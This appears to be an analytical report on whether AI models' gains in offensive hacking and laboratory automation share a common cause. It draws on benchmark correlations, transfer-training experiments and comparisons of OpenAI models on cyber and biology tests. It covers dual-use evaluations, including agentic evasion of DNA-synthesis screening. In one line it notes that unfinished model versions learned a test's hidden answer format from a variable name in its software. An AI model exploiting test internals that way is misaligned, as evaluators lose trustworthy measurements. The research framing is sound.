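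Removing the trend over time has so far weakened the correlations between real scores less than those between the invented ones. Krakauer fitted a straight line to 19 models' scores against release date on each of five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. Removing it lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Something other than a steady rise over time must therefore link the tests. Model size is an obvious candidate, because developers release small and large models at the same time and the small ones tend to do worse on everything.

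Zhu's adjustment for release date had a larger but less certain effect. It lowered the general factor's share of the variation that tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Zhu stresses that release date reflects everything that changes with newer models, including real progress, so adjusting for it can remove some of the ability that researchers are trying to detect.

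*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined how model size relates to open models' scores on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. A dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variation in scores, and model size predicted nearly half of the differences between models on this factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the correlation but not most of it.

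Kearns then built a model that includes size and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The curve, which changes the scale of the scores, probably mattered more than the separation of size from ability, which Kearns credits, because a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. A similar change of scale had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, where it raised the general factor's share to 92%. The strength of a general factor therefore depends partly on how researchers scale the scores.

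A general factor can also appear when no general ability exists and nothing changes over time. Krakauer cites an argument that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made in 1916. If tests each draw on a random 60 of 100 small, unrelated skills, any two tests share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for about 64% of the variation, more than is typical of human test scores. Hacking and laboratory automation could likewise share skills, such as using Python, reading error messages and searching documentation, without relying on a single ability to pursue goals.

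### Growth in time horizons across domains

Time horizons can also be used to compare rates of growth across domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving software, using data up to 2025.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software and competitive programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
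| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

For most benchmarks, METR did not run new experiments. Where it had only an overall percentage score, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its software tasks, an assumption that can produce large errors. Video length hardly affected success on video questions, so METR did not calculate a horizon for them. METR also cautions that its benchmarks come mostly from domains where AI is relatively strong.

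Similar growth in so many domains suggests a common cause, but the difference in levels complicates this explanation. If the computer-use horizon is 50 times shorter than the software horizon, and failures occur at a constant rate, an agent fails 50 times as often per minute of human work when using a computer as it does on software tasks. Failures that the two kinds of task share can then make up at most a fiftieth of the computer-use failures. Eliminating all of them would lengthen the computer-use horizon by only about 2%, which is too little to explain why it doubled every few months.

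Most of the improvement in computer use must therefore have had another source. Agents may have become better at recovering from errors of every kind, which would count as general goal pursuit, or developers may have fixed problems specific to computer use. METR mentions that one computer-use benchmark's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. More accurate clicking would help very little with writing an exploit or choosing a reagent.

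METR's software time horizon has since grown faster. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is still fairly close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking.

Progress was less impressive on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is more like choosing the next experiment than writing a robot's instructions, because it is hard to tell immediately whether an evaluation or an experiment was a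 good choice. The software horizon may therefore be a poor guide to progress at level 3 of laboratory work. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but they give no time horizon for laboratory work to compare with the one for software.

### No dataset covers both skills

A direct test of the hypothesis would need scores for the same models on offensive hacking and on laboratory automation. The studies of general factors and time horizons don't include such scores.

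| Source | What its tests cover | Hacking | Laboratory automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Standard tests of general ability | No | No |
| Zhu | Science, coding, long documents, instructions, professional and tool-based work | No | No |
| Hardy and colleagues | Instructions, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge | No | No |
| Kearns | Short reasoning puzzles | No | No |
| Krakauer | Knowledge, mathematics, coding, science questions | No | No |
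| Epoch AI's two components | Mathematics, coding, science, games, vision, computer use | None among the most heavily weighted tests | None among the most heavily weighted tests |
| METR's comparison of domains | Software, mathematics, science questions, computer use, video, driving | Only mixed into the software tasks | No |

Command-line tasks are the nearest substitute for tests of hacking, and science questions are the nearest substitute for tests of laboratory work, but neither is close enough. A command-line task may involve no attack, and a model can answer a chemistry question without choosing an experiment.

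Some of the missing data may be obtainable. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June, on subjects including cybersecurity and research-level physics but not laboratory work. METR had listed CVE-Bench, a hacking test, and ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, as candidates for future work on time horizons. But ProtocolQA would have covered only level 1 of laboratory work, where a model gives advice.

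These studies therefore don't establish the correlation between hacking and laboratory automation, or its cause. The 75% and 79.4% figures describe other tests. Even knowing how strongly each skill depends on a general factor would not be enough to determine the correlation. If hacking had a loading of 0.8 on the factor and laboratory automation had one of 0.7, the factor alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. But the parts of the two skills that the factor doesn't explain could be positively or negatively correlated with each other, so the actual correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99.

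A useful dataset would contain many models' scores on both hacking tests and laboratory tasks at levels 3 and 4, measured under equal conditions. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would remove most of the time trend. Models from different developers would be especially informative, because developers put their effort into different skills. Researchers would also need each model's size, its training computation and the amount of practice it had in each domain. Developers of frontier models rarely publish model size. The amount of practice is probably the most important of the three for testing the rival explanation that developers trained models for each domain separately.

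Controlling for coding skill would address the most serious rival. If *r*(HL) is the correlation between hacking and laboratory scores, and *r*(HC) and *r*(LC) are their correlations with coding, the correlation that remains with coding held fixed is:

(*r*(HL) − *r*(HC) × *r*(LC)) / √((1 − *r*(HC)²) × (1 − *r*(LC)²))

If hacking and laboratory scores correlated at 0.8, and each correlated at 0.85 with coding scores, the correlation between hacking and laboratory scores would fall to 0.28 after controlling for coding. Researchers could then measure general goal pursuit on tasks without code and check whether it accounts for the remaining correlation. But no test measures coding perfectly, so some of the 0.28 could still reflect coding skill that the test missed. Testing more models would not solve that problem, but training a model in one domain and testing it in the other might.

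## Does training in one domain improve performance in another?

Training a model in one domain sometimes improves its performance in another, but usually by much less than in the trained domain, and sometimes it makes the model worse elsewhere. Training experiments are the most direct test of the common-cause hypothesis because researchers control what changes. They train a copy of a model on tasks from one domain, then test both the original and the copy on tasks from another domain. The two models have the same size, age and earlier training, so these can't explain any difference in their scores.

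### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking skills. They attribute those skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, most of the jump in exploit writing came from training for other purposes. That counts against the explanation that developers improved hacking and laboratory work by training for each separately.

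Shared coding skill remains a possible explanation, since code is one of the three improvements Anthropic names. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Patching is ordinary software work, and a model that practises it learns a lot about how software breaks. Autonomy is the closest of the three to general goal pursuit, but Anthropic doesn't say how much autonomy contributed. To find out, the company would have had to train versions of the model that each lacked one of the three improvements.

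The word "explicitly" also rules out only a training programme aimed at hacking, and perhaps not a few security problems among thousands of coding tasks. An earlier jump seems to have had mixed causes. Success on Irregular's hardest private challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes this to a combination of better reasoning, better-curated training data and improved scaffolding.

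Anthropic's explanation also covers only hacking. Even if autonomy had produced the whole jump in hacking ability, we would not know whether it produced the gains in laboratory work.

### How reinforcement learning works

Most transfer experiments use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the strength of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

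advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 on two attempts and 0 on the other six. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including the pointless ones, but the effects on pointless actions should roughly cancel out over many tasks because those actions appear in failures too.

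If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. This is a serious problem on long tasks, which an untrained model may never complete. Researchers address this by giving partial credit, or by starting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, in this case successful runs, often from a stronger model.

A model can earn a high score in different ways, so reinforcement learning may strengthen a habit that helps across domains, such as checking results, or a trick that works only with one set of tools. Testing the model in another domain is one way to tell which.

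### From office work to software

The best evidence of transfer between dissimilar kinds of work comes from an experiment by Surge AI. Ritchie and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, scheduling and web research. None was a software-engineering task. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use, and a program checked the final files against a list of criteria.

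Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report the fullest set of results in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They first trained an open model to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained it on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, giving it eight attempts at each task and partial credit for every criterion it met.

| Test | Before training | After training |
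|---|---|---|
| 40 new office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench: customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4: calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2: command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 more tasks solved out of 731. Luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gain that large. But Surge AI trained the model only once, so we don't know how much the result would vary across training runs.

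The researchers compared runs from before and after training, using Claude Opus 4.8 to trace each failure to its origin. They found improvements in all four behaviours they group under goal-directed execution. For example, when the original model had to plan a student's timetable using only second-year courses, it rejected a first-year statistics course but later added it while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote correct code, then undid it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model made neither mistake.

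These examples come from the 103 tasks that only the trained model solved, so they can't show how often each behaviour improved. Across all 731 software tasks, the share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, the share of retrieved information that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and its average change to the software shrank from 416 added lines to 112. We would expect more testing and less repetition from a model that had become better at pursuing goals.

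Several features of the experiment make the cause less certain:

- The office tasks included some work with terminals and the command line, so the training was not entirely free of coding-related practice.
- Kimi K2.6's runs may have taught the model good working habits that it would not have learned from the tasks alone. The researchers didn't test the two stages of training separately.
- Low-scoring attempts could earn up to 0.40 for using tools, trying several different ones and finishing normally. This may have taught the model to use more of its existing ability, rather than giving it a new one.

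Surge AI also didn't train a copy of the model on an equal amount of software work, so we can't tell how practice on office tasks compares with direct practice. A second and third pass through the same tasks made the model worse. Surge AI concludes that long tasks are expensive to create but can have broad effects, though it sells training data and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Replication by an independent group would make the evidence much stronger.

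In a later experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks, which improved its scores on six outside benchmarks. One of these benchmarks has tasks that last several hours, longer than any in the training. This is evidence that the gains transfer to longer tasks, but because the training was in coding, we can't tell whether the model became better at pursuing goals or just better at coding.

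### Mathematics, code and knowledge

Two studies of single-answer questions suggest that transfer depends on both the training method and the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, one copy's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. Another copy, trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, improved almost as much on the science questions, but its coding score fell to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

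Some of the apparent transfer may be superficial. On planning questions, the score of the copy trained by reinforcement learning rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, but two copies trained by imitation scored about 69%. The starting model had little training in answering questions, so all three copies may have learned mainly to give an answer in the expected form. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics, and most had not carried their gains over to other domains.

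Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner design in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained three copies of a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on subjects that require more knowledge. All other settings were the same.

Training a copy of the model on mathematics improved its coding, but the copies trained on mathematics and on code both got worse at medical, legal and financial questions. The copy trained on knowledge got better at mathematics but, oddly, worse at knowledge-heavy questions. On average, mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores in other domains by 1.8 points, and the gap between the two widened as training continued.

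There is good reason to doubt that frontier models behave the same way. If they did, training in mathematics and code would help with hacking and robot code, but not much with choosing experiments, which depends on knowing some biology. But Ritchie and colleagues suggest that office training helped their model apply knowledge it already had. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has little knowledge to apply, whereas a frontier model already outscores experts on many biology questions.

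### Agents in unfamiliar settings

Experiments with agents test the hypothesis more directly, because an agent has to act on results. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a household, a crafting game and a grid world. The larger of the two models improved by an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained and by 3.4 points in the others.

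One of the four environments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to laboratory work. SciWorld is a text simulation of a laboratory in which an agent uses instruments and materials to carry out experiments. The 8-billion-parameter model used in the study almost never succeeded there until it was trained to imitate expert examples, which raised its success rate to 18.0%.

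A simple ratio puts the two studies on the same scale:

transfer ratio = (gain in B from training in A) / (gain in B from training in B)

A ratio of 1 means training in A improves performance in B as much as training in B directly. A ratio of 0 means it has no effect on performance in B, and a negative ratio means it makes performance in B worse.

| Trained in | Tested in | Score before | Score after | Score after direct training | Transfer ratio |
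|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Online shop | 28.6 | 47.1 | 86.5 | 0.32 |
| Grid world | Online shop | 28.6 | 10.3 | 86.5 | −0.32 |
| Household | Simulated laboratory | 18.0 | 10.0 | 38.2 | −0.40 |
| Online shop | Simulated laboratory | 18.0 | 13.8 | 38.2 | −0.21 |
| Box-pushing puzzles | Simulated laboratory | 18.0 | 13.0 | 38.2 | −0.25 |

Even the success in the first row is only weak evidence for a general ability. The original agent pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar. After practising with a search engine, it searched for the key details instead. Writing good search queries is useful in both environments, much as Python is useful in both hacking and laboratory automation.

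Training in the grid world hurt performance in other environments because the grid world listed the permitted actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to rely on the list and struggled in environments without one. Agents trained elsewhere adapted badly to the household environment, where a wrong action produced only the reply "Nothing happens". Real experiments can be just as uninformative when they fail.

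Training on household tasks, shopping or puzzles lowered the model's score in the simulated laboratory. Household training lowered it the most, even though household tasks resemble the laboratory tasks more than shopping or puzzles do. Liu, Guan and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions the model read during training, which forced it to pick out what mattered. With this change, the model scored 12.5% in the laboratory after household training and 15.5% after shopping training, both still below its starting score. Laboratory training also lowered scores in each of the other three environments, by 2.1 to 2.5 points.

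These results refute the idea that any practice at multi-step tasks builds general goal pursuit, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that varied practice does. Both studies trained small models in one narrow environment at a time, whereas Surge AI's tasks covered 27 categories and frontier developers can train on far more variety. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on all five environments together, it did well in all of them, but no unfamiliar environment was left to test it in.

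### Specialised training for hacking

Coding practice doesn't always help with hacking either. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing 32-billion-parameter model trained for software-engineering agents. It solved an average of 12.7% of the puzzles in three security benchmarks, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. This is some evidence against the shared-coding explanation, but the software model came from a different starting version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training.

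The low score may also reflect rigid habits more than lost ability. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter software model solved none of the puzzles, while a related general model solved 10.8%. After both were trained to imitate the same set of hacking runs, the software model scored 16.7% and the general model 16.8%.

Direct practice had a large effect. Training on 9,464 simulated hacking runs raised the score of another 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, from 22.0% to 33.4%. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 31.9% for a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on only 486 runs, which had been checked in working environments. So few examples can't have taught the model much new computer science, and probably taught it mostly how to use what it already knew in this kind of task.

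A frontier developer could therefore have trained a model specifically for hacking, and such training can take little effort. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a shortage of security tasks with checkable answers, but the CTF-Dojo team's software reduced it by automatically building reliable environments for 650 of 658 existing puzzles.

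OpenAI's cybersecurity models may not show how much specialised training adds to a frontier model. ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests during approved security work and did not intend it to score much higher than GPT-5.5. An updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, up from 81.8% for the first preview, according to the security news site CyberMaterial. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as a "cybersecurity-specific model", while Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

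A model can score higher on hacking tasks by refusing fewer of them, even if it is no better at hacking. For example, a model that refuses 10% of tasks and solves 90% of the rest scores 81%. If a new version refuses only 5% and still solves 90% of the rest, it scores 85.5%.

Even a real gain in skill would show only that specialised training could still add something to the general model, not how that model acquired the skill it already had. A negligible gain would be just as ambiguous, because the general model might have enough general ability to need no specialised practice, or it might already have had plenty. The same applies to models that a developer specialises for the life sciences. Extra biology training could improve a model's advice about protocols without making it better at choosing experiments.

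A more useful test would compare a cybersecurity model with the general model it came from on laboratory tasks, and a life-science model with its general counterpart on hacking tasks. If specialised practice improved goal pursuit, some of the gain should appear in the other domain.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies trained a model on hacking and tested it on laboratory automation, or did the reverse. The closest results are the performance losses in SciWorld after training on shopping, housework and puzzles.

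A decisive experiment would start with several copies of one capable model and give each copy the same amount of a different kind of training. Every copy would then take the same tests of hacking, robot code and choosing experiments. The explanations make different predictions:

| Training | If general goal pursuit matters most | If shared coding skill matters most | If the skills are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
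| Long tasks without code, security or biology | Hacking and choice of experiments improve | Little change | Little change |
| Short coding problems | Small gains on long tasks | Hacking and robot code improve | Little change |
| Hacking | Choice of experiments improves | Robot code improves, choice of experiments does not | No gain in laboratory work |
| Choosing simulated experiments, without code | Hacking improves, mainly on long tasks | Little change in hacking | Little change in hacking |

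The researchers should also train one more copy on short questions about unrelated subjects, to reveal any gain from extra training of any kind. In the tests, they would need to give every copy the same tools and token budget, and count refusals separately from failures. They should repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same training can produce different models.

The laboratory tests would need many more tasks than most now have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of *d* when the success rate is about *p*, each copy needs roughly this many tasks:

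*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Detecting a gain like the one on SWE-Bench Pro, from 20.5% to 26.3%, would take about 840 tasks. Giving every copy the same tasks would reduce that number somewhat, but ABC-Bench has only one robot task, and even BioBasicsBench has only 100 problems.

Success would show that practice in one domain can improve the other, but not that frontier models actually improved this way. To show that, a developer would have to train several versions of a new frontier model. The first would leave out the hacking and laboratory tasks, the second would leave out long general tasks that don't involve code, and the third would leave out both. If the first version kept most of the gains in both domains and the second lost most of them, that would strongly support the common-cause hypothesis. The third version would show how much the two kinds of training depend on each other.

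## When a new model leaps ahead at hacking, does its laboratory work leap too?

Some laboratory skills improve sharply too. GPT-6 Astra took over the defended Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do. Astra was also much better than Sol at reading raw laboratory data and at rebuilding biological software from published papers. But it was hardly better at predicting how viruses behave, and it did worse on one test of specialised biological knowledge.

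OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other, so comparing them removes much of the time trend that inflates correlations between scores. The comparison is still not an experiment, because we don't know how much training in hacking or biology either model received.

### The same two models in both domains

The tests use different scales. One rough way to compare gains is to ask how much of the distance between Sol's score and a perfect score Astra covered:

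share of gap closed = (Astra − Sol) / (perfect score − Sol)

On FrontierCyber, for example, Sol left 192 of 226 challenges unsolved. Astra solved 52 more than Sol, which closes 27% of the gap.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineers private programs | 68.7% | 99.2% | 97% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carries out long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | 44% |
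| Sandbox Bench | Exploits flaws in software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 43% |
| FrontierCyber | Finds and exploits flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 27% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilds biological AI models from papers | 69% | 83% | 45% |
| BioBasicsBench | Interprets raw laboratory data | 43.8% | 66.7% | 41% |
| SHP2 | Predicts how changes to a protein affect it | 0.30 | 0.40 | 14% |
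| Cell entry | Predicts which viral proteins let particles into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Capsid packaging | Predicts which viral shells assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answers difficult biology questions | 66.5% | 65.9% | −2% |
| World-Class Biology | Answers highly specialised questions | 67.6% | 61.6% | −19% |

The last column is only a guide, because ReproBAIT scores a model as a percentage of the published performance, which the model can exceed, and no model could score a perfect 1 when predicting noisy measurements. On the three prediction tests, Astra closed a third of the gap to the threshold OpenAI set for SHP2, 6% of the gap for cell entry and none of it for capsid packaging.

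Sandbox Bench is good evidence that the hacking gains are real. 21 of its 22 flaws were previously unknown, so Astra can't have memorized them from its training data.

The three prediction tests come closest to design work in biology. In the capsid packaging test, the model gets measurements for 5,000 variants of a gene-delivery virus's protein shell and predicts the results for 1,100 others. In the SHP2 test, which covers 411 variants of a well-studied human protein, it gets results for about half and predicts the rest. In the cell entry test, it ranks combinations of viral surface proteins and mammalian receptors. Academics had tested these combinations using particles that can't reproduce.

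Even the SHP2 gain is uncertain. OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, one of them a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse, and the table gives the better of their scores on each prediction test. On SHP2 the two versions scored 0.40 and 0.35, a difference half as large as Astra's lead over Sol. On cell entry the standard version scored 0.42, slightly below Sol.

If predicting experimental results counts as laboratory work, these scores refute version (c) of the claim, in which a gain in one domain predicts an equal gain in the other. Astra made little or no progress on the three tests, even though none of them is saturated. The scores are weaker evidence against version (b), because none of the tests requires the model to run an experiment, notice that it has failed and try something else.

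### Reading raw data

BioBasicsBench is the main evidence that laboratory work leapt too. OpenAI built it from real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo. OpenAI argues that benchmarks based on images selected for scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. The 100 tasks use photographs of gels and bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. The model has to interpret them, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

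DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that Astra earned 66.7% of the available points at a high reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for Sol. With 100 tasks scored between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference is at most about seven points, so a gain of almost 23 points is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of tasks.

The reason for the gain is less clear. A model could read a gel more accurately because it sees better, writes better code to measure the image, or checks its first impression against the controls. Only the last is general goal pursuit. Two of Astra's remaining mistakes illustrate the difference. When counting colonies, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, ending up about 12% too high, which is mostly a failure of vision. In another task, it correctly distinguished two band patterns on a gel, but then matched them to the wrong samples and picked the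 wrong colony. That is closer to losing track of state, which could just as easily spoil an attack on a network.

### Why "Critical" and "High" are not quantities

OpenAI's risk labels seem to give a simpler answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol High in both cybersecurity and biology. Astra is one level higher in cybersecurity, at Critical, and still High in biology, though the unchanged label may not mean that its biology capabilities stayed the same.

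But the levels describe possible harm, and OpenAI defines them differently in each domain. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical means it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people. That cycle requires a laboratory, whereas a model can meet the cybersecurity definition entirely inside a computer.

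The evidence behind the labels differs too. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a real browser and a real operating system. In biology, OpenAI ruled out Critical because Astra stayed below the thresholds on four prediction tests, the three in the table and one on how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. It assigned the High label as a precaution, based on written tests, and might revise it after trials in a wet lab. Since a label covers a wide range of ability, Astra could have improved a great deal at biology without leaving High.

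### Refusals and saturated tests

Biology scores are also harder to interpret because models often refuse the questions. Evaluators report refusal-adjusted scores but calculate them differently. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out. The table applies both methods to Astra's scores on OpenAI's four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The column that leaves refusals out is calculated from the other two.

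| Test | Expert threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

Whether Astra beats the experts on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, and the scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. Its underlying ability could lie anywhere between 63%, if it would have got all the refused questions wrong, and 90%, if it would have got them all right.

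Counting refusals as correct can also raise scores when ability hasn't changed. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it answered them all. If it refuses 10% of them at random, its adjusted score is 64%. If its successor has the same ability but refuses 30% at random, the adjusted score is 72%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. SecureBio's method avoids this problem but assumes that the refused questions are as hard as the others. Testing a helpful-only version gives a cleaner measure than either correction.

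Saturation, by contrast, hides progress. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench for this reason. Evaluators have replaced saturated cybersecurity tests with tests on whole networks, but the written laboratory tests have no equally demanding successor that many models have taken.

ProtocolQA isn't saturated. Each of its 108 questions describes a common published protocol with a serious error and the poor result it produced, then asks how to fix it. Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, however refusals are counted. AISI found that models had overtaken experts at troubleshooting by mid-2024, but it used different questions, and OpenAI's threshold is higher than the average expert's score.

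One older test shows that a drop in score can be misleading. It presents five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so both models probably often named several candidates or none, since nobody had told them that only one binds. Some unfinished versions of the model learned this anyway from the name of a variable in the test software. OpenAI is retiring the test.

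### The next model

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, took over Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biology. The model gained about three points on virology questions, reaching roughly 61%, and improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but its scores fell on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

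On ReproBAIT, SecureBio's version of the model without safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. On some tasks, then, the agent's reproduction of a biological AI tool worked better than the original.

Creative work in biology seems to have lagged behind. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit novel ideas about threats from a version of the model without safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in new ways. The experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, so a more persistent expert might have got more out of it. Still, an agent could improve at persisting with a goal without improving at having original ideas.

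### Do the gains follow the software?

Reproducing a published AI model for biology is mostly software engineering, because the agent reads papers, writes code, trains a model and measures how well it works. Astra closed as much of the gap on ReproBAIT, which tests this work, as on most of the hacking tests, while its scores on written biology questions either fell or hardly changed. SecureBio also found that Astra was the first model to produce usable protein designs within the time and computation allowed. It had already found Sol strong at both kinds of work. So far, the amount of software in a task seems to predict Astra's gains better than the task's subject does, which fits the coding explanation.

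But Astra did no better than Sol on the capsid test, even though it could write Python, search the web and try out its prediction method on the 5,000 examples before submitting. Their scores on SecureBio's agentic test of evading DNA-synthesis screening were also nearly the same, at 0.726 for Sol and 0.728 for Astra, both without safeguards. Software can make a gain possible, but the capsid data may not contain enough information about the molecules for a better programmer to use.

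The flat scores on written questions are little evidence about goal pursuit, since answering a question takes only one step. There is also no equivalent comparison within hacking, where every practical test involves software. The closest alternative would be to give both models a written exam on computer security. If Astra hardly beat Sol there either, that would suggest it had improved at long practical tasks rather than at hacking as such.

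To separate the effects of software skill and goal pursuit in biology, we need results for both models on long laboratory tasks that involve little code. No published test provides these. ABC-Bench's robot task is mostly code and was saturated before Astra appeared. But one benchmark gives a good idea of what Astra itself can and can't do.

### Choosing the next experiment

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, describe 20 tasks that their company, Gamow Labs, built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent gets the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and it decides on the next step. It then passes or fails each of 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Five agents attempted each task once.

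GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%. The other three agents passed between 18% and 30%. Together, the five passed 47% of the criteria for saying what something was, but 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. Astra passed 3% of the 70 experiment design criteria and Opus 5.5 passed 9%. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Opus 5.5 took a median of 35 minutes per task and Astra took five, but their overall scores were nearly equal, so more time didn't seem to help much.

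In one task, four compounds killed cells, and one of them triggered an unusually strong early signal. The records didn't show whether the signal caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that would settle this, but all ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues then added one sentence to Astra's instructions: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra's score rose from 4 out of 20 to 15.

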